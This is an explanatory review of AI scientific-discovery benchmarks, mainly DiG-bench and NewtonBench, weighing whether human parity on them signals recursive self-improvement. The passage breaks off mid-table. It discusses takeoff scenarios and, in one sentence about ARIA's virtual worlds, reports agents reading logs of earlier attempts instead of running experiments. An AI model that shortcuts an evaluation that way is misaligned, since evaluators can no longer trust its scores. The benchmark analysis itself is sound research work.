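# Scientific discovery benchmarks for AI, and whether human parity on them signals takeoff

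## The forecast that parity in discovery would start a takeoff

Discovery benchmarks test whether an AI system can find out something that nobody told it, such as the hidden rules of a game, a law that governs a simulated laboratory, a better method for a familiar problem, or the answer to an open question. One of them, DiG-bench, is a set of 70 text games whose rules and goals players must work out by playing. In issue 469 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, dated 17 August 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that AI would reach human parity on DiG-bench by the middle of 2027. He wrote that people should then expect "things like recursive self-improvement to seriously kick off".

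Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means AI systems improving AI systems, which then become better at making the next improvement. Clark's prediction goes from a score on puzzle games to AI that builds ever better AI in one sentence at the end of a news item, and Clark offered it as a guess. It is still worth examining because anyone can check the first half against a public leaderboard, and the second half summarizes an argument that Clark had been making since the spring and that other writers partly share.

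### The terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems, or this year's system and last year's, can be compared on the same test. In a discovery benchmark, a system can solve the tasks only by finding out something it did not have at the start. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) defines discovery more narrowly, as finding and making sense of unexplained regularities in a way that helps to compress past observations and reason about new situations. In one of its games, for example, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. A player who notices this can replace a long record of where lilies appeared with one rule, and use it to predict where the next lily will grow.

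Human parity means that a model's score equals a stated human baseline, the performance of particular people under particular conditions. Clark did not state a baseline with the forecast, but in the same paragraph compared the best models' 20% on the hardest games with people's 100%.

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it needs surrounding software, called a harness, to play a game or run an experiment. A basic harness only feeds the model observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. An agentic harness adds tools such as code execution, files and planning. Any score therefore reflects both the model and its harness.

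A task is verifiable if a computer can check success quickly and automatically, as with winning a game or making a program run faster. In open-ended research, the researcher must also choose the question, the method and the standard of success. Much of the argument about AI and discovery depends on this difference. Clark reported in *Import AI 467* that an OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, and described these as fields where solutions are easy to verify. Clark left open whether AI could come up with its own questions.

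AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce better AI systems: cleaning data, writing and debugging training code, running experiments, and deciding which experiments are worth the computing time. A takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does the R&D.

### The forecast of May 2026 and the missing ingredient

On 4 May 2026, three months before the forecast about DiG-bench, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that the chance of AI R&D with no human involved by the end of 2028 was 60% or more. Clark described this as a system that could "plausibly autonomously build its own successor". A few days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the forecast as a 60%+ chance of a model fully training its successor by that date. The wordings are close, but Clark's definition concerns what a system is able to do, and a company could own such a system and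 decline to let it run.

The essay draws on many benchmark results in coding, reproducing published papers, and tuning and speeding up other models. Clark concedes that each of these tests has flaws and bases the argument on their combined trend. Clark concludes that AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. How much of AI *research* it can automate is unclear, because research may need something that engineering does not.

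Clark asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or more like Lego, and leans towards Lego. In Clark's account, most progress comes from taking a system that works, making some part of it bigger, fixing what breaks and repeating the process. Ideas that change the field are rare, and Clark's examples are the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and the mixture-of-experts model. Clark thinks that fairly uncreative AI could still advance itself without such ideas, only more slowly.

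Clark nonetheless gave automated AI R&D only a 30% chance for 2027, because of doubts about AI's creativity. Clark argues that AI research needs some "heterodox insights", which AI had not yet shown in a major way. If automated AI R&D has not arrived by the end of 2028, Clark said, that would count against the whole view. It would mean that the current approach to building AI has some fundamental deficiency, which people will need new inventions to overcome.

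The August forecast is best read as a reply to that reservation. Two issues earlier, Clark had covered an experiment in which an AI agent handled the engineering of two research projects well but failed to produce original work in either, and he took it as a sign that RSI might come later than expected. DiG-bench then offered a way to track at least part of what the agent lacked. Clark describes such tests as attempts to isolate a prerequisite for creativity, the ability to discover useful, undocumented things about an unfamiliar situation without help. A system could have this ability and still lack something else that creativity requires.

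Clark later revised these dates, writing in *Import AI 476* in October that full RSI now looked more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. Clark gave no new percentage. The reasons were AI's results in mathematics and a new benchmark of research taste, meaning skill in designing experiments and interpreting their outcomes; they did not include DiG-bench. By the middle of the month, Patrika's *रिकर्सिव सेल्फ-इम्प्रूवमेंट* (2026) had reported the 2027 date in Hindi.

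Others have reached similar conclusions by similar reasoning. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) considered what AI's progress on verifiable tasks implied for AI research. He concluded that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away at most, and possibly a couple of months. Patel had thought otherwise earlier in the year.

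### Good's argument of 1965

The idea that machines might improve machines is much older than the systems Clark writes about. The statistician I. J. Good gave it its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected the first such machine by 2000.

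The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the argument as three premises in *The Singularity* (2010). The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon afterwards. The third is that, soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. All three assume that we can measure intelligence and compare it across systems. They also apply only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, a lack of desire to go on, or active prevention. Prevention is possible. Clark reported that in 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

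Chalmers also distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines is smarter than the last, from a "speed explosion", in which faster processors lead to faster designers, who produce still faster processors in less time. Either could happen without the other, though people tend to conflate them.

Good's argument and Clark's forecast reach roughly the same conclusion from very different premises. Good's machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, which by definition includes designing machines. A model that equals people on DiG-bench has equalled them at 70 text games. That doesn't by definition include the ability to build AI, so a forecaster who starts there needs argument and evidence to show that the model could also design machines.

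### Self-improvement and transformation

Discussions of takeoff often conflate RSI with transformative capability, a broader term for ability great enough to change the economy or science as a whole. Clark writes about both. In a lecture at the IMF meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, reprinted in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), Clark claimed that the "singularity" had begun, meaning a period in which science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the advances. This claim is about science in general, and someone could accept it while doubting that AI will soon improve itself.

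AI could transform the economy without recursive self-improvement (RSI). The lecture cites modelling in which US GDP reaches $44 trillion by 2030. The modelling assumes that AI can complete a broad range of tasks on its own and that it spreads quickly through the economy, but it does not assume self-improvement. Human researchers could build such systems with ordinary methods and at the usual pace, and the economy would still change.

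RSI could also come without transformation, at least for a while. Clark applies Amdahl's law, a principle from computing which holds that speeding up one part of a process can never save more time than that part took. If a new drug needs three years in the laboratory and seven in trials and approval, an AI that did the laboratory work in an afternoon would still leave a wait of seven years. AI research happens mostly inside computers, so it might advance quickly while physical steps and human decisions slow progress in medicine, construction and farming.

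Parity on a discovery test might be good evidence that AI will soon become very useful to scientists but poor evidence that it will soon improve itself, or the reverse. Clark's August forecast refers to the second outcome, recursive self-improvement (RSI).

### Four links

Between the score and the takeoff lie four claims. Clark does not list them, but the forecast needs each one:

1. The score measures discovery.
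2. Discovery in the benchmark carries over to real research.
3. The ability is enough to automate AI R&D.
4. Automated AI R&D speeds itself up.

The score would not measure discovery if models could win by other means. A model might have seen the test's material, or close copies of it, in its training data, which researchers call contamination. It might also try many moves until something works, without ever understanding the rule. The score can also understate a model's ability to make discoveries. Battleday and colleagues kept their games to short strings of text because a system with poor vision could fail a visual game even if it were good at discovery.

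If the score is sound, whether the ability carries over to research depends on how closely games resemble research. A game's designer has put in a rule to find and a win condition that confirms the finding within minutes. A researcher may spend a year on a question that turns out to be unanswerable or the wrong one to ask. Clark argued in the IMF lecture that success at frontier science takes creative problem-solving, and that AI with this ability should be able to apply it in many domains, "including certainly AI research itself". That argument starts from success at actual science, so applying it to a game score also requires showing that skill at games carries over to science.

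An AI that makes real discoveries might still be unable to run AI R&D alone. The work also requires engineering, managing long projects, judging where to use scarce computing power, and knowing when to abandon a failing approach. If people must still supply even one essential part, that part limits the pace, as in the drug example. The forecast therefore relies heavily on Clark's May essay, which argues that AI can already do most of the engineering and that creativity is the main thing still missing.

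Finally, automation does not guarantee acceleration. An AI laboratory with no human staff could produce improvements at a steady rate, or at a falling rate if each improvement is harder to find than the one before. A takeoff requires the gains from one round to make the next round faster or larger. This claim is the closest counterpart to Chalmers's last premise, and the only one of the four that Good also has to defend, because the other three follow from his definition of the ultraintelligent machine.

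Each of the four claims depends on the one before it, so strong evidence for one cannot make up for the failure of another. If contamination produced the score, for example, it hardly matters how well real discovery would carry over to research, because nobody has shown any real discovery. A person can also find every claim quite likely and still have reason to doubt the conclusion. For illustration, if each claim has an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it are, all four together have about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 90% each, the chance is about 66%.

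Some people who know the field well accept parts of this forecast without accepting the rest. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises a conversation between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027, but puts the median date for full automation at 2040. He gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

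If one link in this argument fails, the score no longer implies a takeoff, though a takeoff could still happen another way. Clark's own May essay describes a scenario in which AI without much creativity automates its own development through sheer engineering. RSI might then begin while models still scored below humans on DiG-bench.

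## DiG-bench: games whose rules must be discovered

Human experts made the 70 games in DiG-bench by hand, and each has its own symbols, laws and way of winning. A player starts with a short string of characters and a few permitted keys, with no explanation of either. Battleday and colleagues sorted the games into seven tiers by how hard they are for machines. They published 21 games, three from each tier, and kept the other 49 private for testing.

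DiG-bench's creators built it because they thought existing tests either left out part of discovery or measured something else along with it. In the older ARC-AGI puzzles, a solver sees a few worked examples and must infer the rule behind them, but never chooses what to try next. DiscoveryWorld, a simulation of scientific investigations, requires experiments, but a player's existing knowledge of science affects how well they do.

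### How a game works

A game's state is everything about it that affects what happens next. The player sees an observation, usually one line of letters, numbers and punctuation, and responds with a single character. The game then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state and the player's action, and shows a new observation.

This structure is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the player sees the observation, not the state itself. In some games several states look identical, and a player can tell them apart only from the record of earlier moves, which people and models can both see.

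*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes games of this type with two functions. The transition function T maps a state and an action to the next state: sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). The completion test G equals 1 when a state counts as success. In the textbook form of a POMDP, the player knows the rules and the goal but cannot see the full state. In DiG-bench, the player must also infer T and G from the history of observations and actions.

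Each game has 1 to 16 levels, and each level has a step limit. A player who runs out of steps loses a life and restarts the level. The player also loses a life by reaching certain states, and the game ends when no lives are left. Most games have fewer than ten possible actions, though Clark gives a range from 2 to 34. A key's effect can change mid-game.

A model wins a game only if it clears every level, and its score is the share of games it wins. A model that clears seven of eight levels in a game therefore gets no more credit for it than one that clears none.

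Many games also have a sandbox called creative mode, which the player enters and leaves with the slash key. Its rules are the same as the main game's or close to them. Steps taken there count against a separate, much larger limit instead of the level's. It usually starts from a different position, so a player can't solve the level there and copy the moves.

### Two of the public games

In game P-21, the player has to get past barriers (shown as v) to reach a goal (g). By the end of level 2, the player has learned that holding an object (n) and activating it with the full-stop key builds a bridge. Level 3 has three barriers in a row, and the bridge is too short.

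The player experiments in creative mode and finds that standing on the symbol ~ triples the effect of an action, so a bridge built from there is three times as long. Back in the main game, they can no longer win level 3 from the position they left, so they let the remaining steps run out and restart the level. This time they carry the ~ to the barriers, stand on it, activate the n, and cross to the goal.

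Nothing on the screen links ~ to bridges. The player has to realize that the rule from level 2 is correct but incomplete, then look for the missing part. They also have to sacrifice an attempt in order to use what they found.

Game P-3 is closer to a laboratory exercise. The player types strings made from the letters a, b, c and d, and the game displays yes or no according to a hidden rule. The player can practice without penalty, then takes an eight-question quiz and loses a life for each wrong answer. Zeng and colleagues recorded how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked through level 3 in their harness, which has the model write its theory of the game as a program and check it against past moves.

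The game accepted "a", and the model guessed that accepted strings end in a. The game then rejected "ba", so the model added that strings must start with a. That rule failed when the game accepted "ac". The model then guessed that a string needs more a's than b's. It tried "baa", "abba" and "cad", and the game rejected only "abba", as the rule predicted. After twelve practice strings, the model answered all eight quiz questions correctly.

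Other games hide different kinds of rules. In P-14, voles run away from beetles. In P-13, knaves, who always lie in the traditional logic puzzle, tell the truth when knights outnumber them. The sliders in P-18 control rate constants, which set the speed of chemical reactions. In P-20, the effect of brackets on a word depends on what the word means. Battleday and colleagues varied the mechanisms so that no single skill would be enough to solve the benchmark.

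A drawback of this variety is that someone who already knows about rate constants, or about knights and knaves, has an advantage, and language models have been trained on text about both. So prior knowledge still plays some part in DiG-bench, even though its designers criticize other tests for depending on it.

### Why text, why new, and why exploring is free

The choice of text rests partly on *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on visual puzzles where the solver must find the rule behind a few examples. First, a model described each picture in words without seeing the others, so that the descriptions couldn't reveal the rule. Then a model looked for the rule using those descriptions. Models did significantly better this way than when they worked from the pictures alone. Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning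 and traced about 80% of failures to mistakes in seeing the picture.

Battleday and colleagues ran a rougher check on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games that come without instructions. They rebuilt five of its public games as short strings of text, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, though the medians were almost the same. Some of the original puzzles have spatial features that a line of text can't reproduce, so the rebuilt games may be easier. Still, the result fits the idea that some apparent reasoning failures are due to poor vision.

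Most plays are also short enough to fit in a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The designers wanted to test whether a model could make a discovery during the game, without retraining or elaborate memory systems.

New and private games are a defence against contamination. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, gives an example from the foundation's earlier puzzles, which use numbers to stand for colours. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, though nobody had told it which number meant which colour. The foundation concluded that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material.

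Keeping the test puzzles secret can't stop a company from training on similar ones. A developer can have a model generate and solve new puzzles in the style of a public set, check the answers automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, intentionally or not.

Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Opus 5 improved far more on ARC-AGI-3 than on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. This suggests that a gain on one set of puzzle games may not carry over fully to another, though it doesn't show that Anthropic trained on the exact tasks.

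Handmade games with varied mechanisms are harder to imitate in bulk, but developers now have DiG-bench's 21 public games to imitate. In the August tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro won similar shares of the public and private games. Google had released that model months before the games came out, so the result shows that the public games are a fair sample of the whole. It doesn't show how well the private games will work as a test of later models.

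DiG-bench also differs from ARC-AGI-3 in how it treats exploration. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a person takes, and gives a lower score to a system that blindly tries many options. Battleday and colleagues wanted players to set up informative situations off the path to the goal, as in the sandbox of P-21, and a penalty for every step would discourage that. They rely on step limits and lives to limit brute force instead.

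Some evidence suggests that these limits are enough. On the levels that both cleared, Gemini 3.1 Pro took 46 steps on average and people took 49, a difference that was not statistically significant, so Gemini evidently didn't win those levels by trying far more moves than a person would. But the levels Gemini could clear are likely the easier ones, so the comparison doesn't cover the games where guessing would be most tempting.

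### Telling a model the rules

A player can understand the rules of a hard game, such as chess, and still lose. If DiG-bench games were hard in this way, a low score would reflect poor planning or trouble keeping track of a long history, and the benchmark would not be measuring discovery.

To find out, Battleday and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro play all 70 games again with a short description of the rules. The description covered how the game behaved and what counted as winning, but gave no strategies or sequences of moves. Gemini won 69 games with the rules and 18 without them. The 18 is generous because it includes any game Gemini won in at least one run. Its average win rate over its runs in the basic harness was 16.7%, or about 12 games.

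Gemini still lost one game when given the rules, but it cleared seven of that game's eight levels, compared with two without the rules. It also almost stopped using creative mode once it had the rules, which is consistent with having used that mode to look for them.

This is good evidence for the first link in Clark's forecast, that the score measures discovery, especially for the hardest games. In the basic harness without the rules, Gemini won none of the 20 games in the top two tiers. With the rules, it lost only one game across all tiers, so it must have won at least 19 of those 20. This shows that Gemini was failing because it did not know the rules, since it could carry out a winning plan in nearly every game once it had them.

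The experiment can't show which part of discovery went wrong. To find a rule, a player has to choose a useful test, notice what changed, think of an explanation and work out the goal. The description supplied the results of all these steps at once. A model might have run good tests but never thought of the right explanation, or it might have thought of it quickly if it had run better tests.

### The results of August 2026

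Battleday and colleagues ran the models between 13 May and 11 August 2026. Eight models played all 70 games in the basic harness, and Opus 5 won 50 of them. Clark's newsletter described an early version of the benchmark, so its results by tier differ from those in the paper.

| Model | Developer | Win rate, all 70 games | Win rate, 20 hardest games | Runs stopped at a cost or time cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
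| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 71.4% | 40% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 25.7% | 10% | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 22.9% | 0% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 16.7% | 0% | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 15.3% | 0% | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 11.4% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | DeepSeek | 4.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Alibaba | 1.4% | 0% | 0 |

The eight models together scored 57 out of 70 when the best result on each game is counted, and 9 out of 20 in the top two tiers. The other seven models added only seven games to Opus 5's total, and only one of those was in the top two tiers.

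Opus 5 leads Kimi K3 by almost 50 points on DiG-bench, but the two are statistically tied on Witness, even though both benchmarks consist of private puzzle games. At least one of the benchmarks must be measuring something narrower than a general ability to work out unfamiliar games.

Battleday and colleagues thought agentic harnesses might help, and tested five combinations of model and harness on the 20 hardest games. Three of the models had also played in the basic harness, and none of them did better with the added tools. For Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this means only that they won no games in either setup.

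The result for Opus 5 is more informative because its harness, Prime Agent, had recently scored 95.5% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, yet Opus 5 did no better in it than in the basic harness. The team took the results as a sign that existing harnesses add little to a model's ability to discover things. That may not hold for harnesses designed for discovery, since GPT-6 Astra later won all 21 public games in one built by Zeng and colleagues, against 19 in the basic harness.

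The exact scores are uncertain because most models played each game only once. When Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra three times on the 21 public games, in the basic harness at medium effort, it won an average of 8.7, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Variation this large makes the order of Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 doubtful, but it cannot explain a 32-game lead over GPT-5.5.

Most of the commercial models could spend up to $200 on a game, while the open-weight models had up to 12 hours. A run that reached its cap counted as a loss, even if the model was still making progress. The cap hardly affected Opus 5, which reached it once. It may have mattered more for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had five runs stopped even though it played only the 20 hardest games, in the Claude Code harness.

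GPT-5.5 had a lower cap of $100. The team also ran it through a service that allowed only about a quarter of its normal context window, so in very long games its earliest moves no longer fit in the window.

The tiers also need careful interpretation, because the team sorted games into them by how difficult the games were for machines. Tier 7 holds the games that current models mostly lose, so some of the low scores there result from this sorting. The order of difficulty may be quite different for people. It might also differ for a new type of model, whose progress up the tiers would then look uneven for reasons that have little to do with its overall ability.

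### The people who played

Human players tried the games on a private website between 23 June and 5 August 2026. Battleday and colleagues invited them through personal and professional networks, approached academics directly, asked professors to nominate students, and recruited from puzzle-solving communities. The players tended to like solving puzzles.

The human players saw the same information as the models, with the history of their moves below the current screen, but the instructions differed slightly. People were told that the games were not easy and would make no sense at first, and that they should take their time and use pen and paper. The models were told that they would earn a bonus for each level they reached. Some people played for more than an hour without a break, and one reported still trying to solve the puzzles during dinner.

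Players could return to a game as often as they liked, but only their first attempt counted, and only if they had never taken a step in that game before. At least one person won each of the 70 games under this rule. The team used the human plays only to confirm that people could beat the games, so the 100% line for humans on its results chart does not mean that any one person won them all.

### Games and other kinds of discovery

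Battleday and colleagues partly agree with Clark about what is at stake. They call AI's ability to make open-ended discoveries in the real world "one of the few remaining bottlenecks to autonomous recursive self-improvement", and want it evaluated carefully for that reason. They state this in their closing discussion without arguing for it, and their games test a much narrower ability.

The DiG-bench paper acknowledges that finding the rules of a game is only one kind of discovery. It also speculates that the latest models do so well because companies now train them on a vast array of simulated environments, and many short games may fall between the ones a model has already practised on. If so, scores on DiG-bench could keep rising as training covers more kinds of games, while research problems that resemble nothing in the training data remain about as hard as before.

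## Simulated laboratories and tasks taken from published research

The rules in DiG-bench are freely invented, and a rule about lilies growing on the graves of roses has little in common with anything a scientist studies. Other teams have tried to make discovery benchmarks more like real science. Some build simulated laboratories with altered laws of nature. Others take published papers, remove the method, and give the problem and data to an agent (a model whose harness lets it take many steps on its own).

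Either way, someone must decide in advance what counts as success. This is easy in a simulation because its builder wrote the law. With real data, nobody knows the true law, so the benchmark needs a substitute, such as the best published result, and an agent may be able to match it without discovering anything.

### Changing the laws of physics

A model that has read physics textbooks can write down Newton's law of gravitation without running an experiment. To prevent this, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) changed the laws in *NewtonBench*. They represented each of 12 well-known laws, including those for gravity, refraction and radioactive decay, as a tree of operations. Then they changed parts of the tree, for example by altering an exponent or replacing a multiplication with an addition. One or two changes make an easy law, one or two more make a medium law, and another one or two make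 a hard law.

| Version | Gravity | Speed of sound in a gas |
|---|---|---|
| Original | F = G m₁m₂ / r² | v = √(γRT / M) |
| Easy | F = G′ m₁m₂ / r^1.5 | v = √(γR′T² / M) |
| Medium | F = G′ (m₁m₂)² / r^1.5 | v = √(γR′T² / M^1.5) |
| Hard | F = G′ (m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5 | v = √(e^γ R′T² / M^1.5) |

The constants G′ and R′ take whatever units make the equation balance, so the altered laws are dimensionally consistent. Some still describe worlds that could hardly exist.

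The team made 108 altered laws and put each one in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the agent chooses the inputs to the hidden law and sees the output. In the other two, the law is one part of a larger apparatus, and the agent sees only the final reading.

In one such apparatus, a pulse of sound travels to a wall and back. The agent sets the distance d, the gas's temperature T, its molar mass M and a property called the adiabatic index, γ, and receives the echo time t. The task description gives the formula t = 2d/v, so the agent can calculate the speed v from each reading and look for the law that determines v. Doubling the temperature cuts the echo time to about 71% of its original value under the real law, and to 50% under the easy altered law. An agent that runs this test can tell that the textbook formula is wrong and that v now rises in proportion to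 T.

The agent gets ten rounds of experiments, with up to 20 combinations of inputs in each, and then submits an equation. Another language model judges whether the equation has the same form as the hidden law, ignoring the values of constants. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 98.3% of 120 test pairs. The main score, symbolic accuracy, is the share of tasks on which the form is right. An equation that fits the data closely but has the wrong form gets no credit on this score, though prediction error is reported separately.

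Altering the laws makes recall much less useful but doesn't rule it out. The Bose–Einstein distribution describes how one class of particles occupies energy levels. One of its easy versions changes a −1 to a +1, which gives the Fermi–Dirac distribution, the textbook formula for the other class of particles. One easy version of Snell's law of refraction swaps the two materials. These are only two of 36 easy laws, so they can't have affected the scores much.

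A more general shortcut is to start from the known law and try small changes until one fits. That is a sensible way to solve these tasks, but scientists seldom know that the correct law is a few changes away from one they already have. They also don't usually start with a complete list of the quantities that matter. Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, point out that NewtonBench gives the agent the relevant variables. An agent can therefore rediscover how force depends on mass without having to come up with the idea of mass.

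### Scores on NewtonBench

When Zheng and colleagues published their results in October 2025, GPT-5 led the 11 models with 72.9%. It found 92.4% of the easy laws in the simplest setting, but only 29.9% of the hard laws in the most complex apparatus.

The original tasks have no measurement error. When the team added a very small amount of random noise (a level of 0.0001) to the readings given to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, its accuracy fell by 13% to 15%. More noise lowered accuracy further, but prediction error stayed fairly stable, so the model was often submitting wrong equations that still predicted well. Real instruments are always noisy, so this weakness matters for forecasting how a model would do in a laboratory.

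Access to a Python interpreter raised GPT-4.1's score from 5.3% to 16.1%, probably because it had been making arithmetic mistakes, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 48.3% to 37.6%. The team suspects that stronger models used the code to refine an early guess instead of looking for a better one, but calls the evidence only suggestive.

More recent scores come from smaller models. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them in November 2026, first in a simple loop of reasoning and action, then in a harness built for discovery. The harness records every hypothesis with the evidence for and against it, proposes four candidates at a time, and makes the model review the whole record before submitting an answer.

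| Model | Simple loop | Discovery harness | Hard laws in the most complex apparatus, discovery harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 72.1% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% | 17.6% |

With the new harness, Muse-Glimmer-30B almost equalled GPT-5's average from a year earlier, though the two tests used different setups. It was still well behind GPT-5 on the hardest tasks. Average scores on this benchmark can therefore rise a good deal while models fail to find most of the hard laws.

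As on DiG-bench, a harness designed for discovery raised the scores. Yu and colleagues analyzed failures in 243 runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In the simple loop, 25.1% of runs failed because the model made claims that its own data didn't support, and 15.7% because it kept a hypothesis after recognizing evidence against it. The harness reduced these to 19.8% and 9.5%. Failures from exploring too few ideas fell less, from 16.9% to 14.8%. Better record-keeping can evidently stop a model from ignoring evidence, but it helps less with coming up with new ideas.

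### Other ways to score an explanation

NewtonBench's scoring works only if the hidden law is a formula. BoxingGym, which Gandhi and colleagues introduced in 2025, has ten simulated environments from fields such as psychology and ecology. An agent runs experiments and then explains its findings in ordinary language. A second agent uses the explanation to predict new outcomes, and the accuracy of these predictions determines the score.

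Scoring an explanation by how well it helps a second agent predict results requires a simulator that can produce new outcomes, but not one correct wording of the answer. But an explanation can be useful without being right. A few rules of thumb might predict well within the range of the test, and the second agent may already know enough about the subject to make up for a poor explanation. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which builds on BoxingGym, scores forecasts for experimental conditions that the agent has not tried, which makes it harder to succeed by summarizing past data.

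DiscoveryWorld, from Jansen and colleagues in 2024, covers more of the scientific process. Its 120 tasks, on topics such as rocket science and radioisotope dating, take place in a virtual world where the agent has to move around, find instruments, form hypotheses and act on the results. The agent gets separate scores for completing the task, taking the relevant steps and finding the explanation. An agent that completes a task by luck, or because it already knows the science, could score well on completion and badly on explanation. The designers must write out the relevant steps and facts for each task in advance, so an agent that makes progress by a route they didn't foresee may get too little credit.

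*An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) measures how many hidden rules an AI system can discover in a virtual world. Rowstron and Chadha, who work at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, built five such worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. Their harness, Albert, assigns different roles to the model, which proposes hypotheses, chooses one to test, and runs the experiment with simulated instruments. Albert has up to 24 hours to submit a theory. Other models then count the hidden rules it found, and people check many of the results.

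A single score for "discovery" would hide how each model's results varied between worlds. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. In the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules.

The scoring is generous because Rowstron and Chadha keep each model's best result from three runs in each world and don't deduct points for false rules. An agent could improve its score by adding plausible guesses to its theory, whereas in real science a false rule can waste years of other people's work.

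ARIA keeps the details of its worlds secret so that they don't end up in training data. But in early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing the experiments, so ARIA now isolates each run.

### Altered laws and real data side by side

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether models that do well in simulated laboratories also do well with real data, because both kinds of task come from the same 118 scientific problems. In the real-data version, the agent gets published data and tries to write a formula that predicts unseen data better than the best published formula does. In the simulated version, the team modifies a published formula, for example by adding a term for how earthquake shaking fades with distance, and the agent has to recover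 the new formula by running experiments. The simulator's noise imitates the scatter in the real data.

The team also tested what the models already knew by asking for the published formula before showing them any data. All 14 models could recall it for 11 of the problems, and none could for 46. Recall helped with the familiar part of the altered laws. On average, models recovered at least the published part for 92% of the problems that all could recall, and for 61% of those that none could. But they recovered the complete altered law only 12% to 13% of the time, however well they knew the original. With the Beer–Lambert law, which concerns the absorption of light, all 14 found the published form but none found the team's change.

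GPT-6 did much better than average, recovering the complete law in 42% of all the problems and in 39% of those whose published formula no model could recall. This is strong evidence that the best models can find structure they haven't memorized. However, AI agents proposed the altered laws, so the new terms may be the kind a language model would naturally think of. Rowstron and Chadha raise the same concern about worlds that models help to create.

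Models that scored high in the simulations generally scored high on real data too (a correlation of 0.83). But GPT-6's score on a problem in simulation had almost no relation to its score on the same problem with real data (0.06). A perfect match was never likely, because one version scores the form of the law and the other scores the accuracy of predictions. Still, a simulated laboratory seems useful for ranking models, but it is a poor guide to which real problems a model will solve. This bears directly on the second link in Clark's forecast, that discovery in a benchmark carries over to research.

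Real data also makes success harder to define. A formula that ties with the best published one gets 50 points out of 100, and GPT-6 averaged 51. But some formulas that fit well make no scientific sense. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Huang and colleagues therefore check each formula against a list of requirements from the scientific literature. When they compared two models' formulas for the same problem, the one with the better fit was also the more valid one 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

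A correct new law could fail a list of requirements taken from the literature if scientists are wrong about one of them. An agent might also fit the data with a lookup table or many adjustable constants, and the team gives such submissions a validity score of zero.

### Taking the instructions away

All these tasks focus on finding a law, but much of research is choosing a method and making it work. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving agents the same research project with different amounts of help. It has 60 projects in 11 fields, and the team tested 18 combinations of model and harness in August 2026.

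In one project, the agent gets snapshots of a changing two-dimensional pattern and has to predict the pattern at a later time and extract some physical quantities. The data come from a variant of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which physicists use to study unstable patterns such as flame fronts.

| Help given | What the agent learns in the pattern project | Average, 18 combinations | GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) | Claude Opus 5 |
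|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | The equation and each step of a program to solve it | 50.91 | 71.78 | 72.29 |
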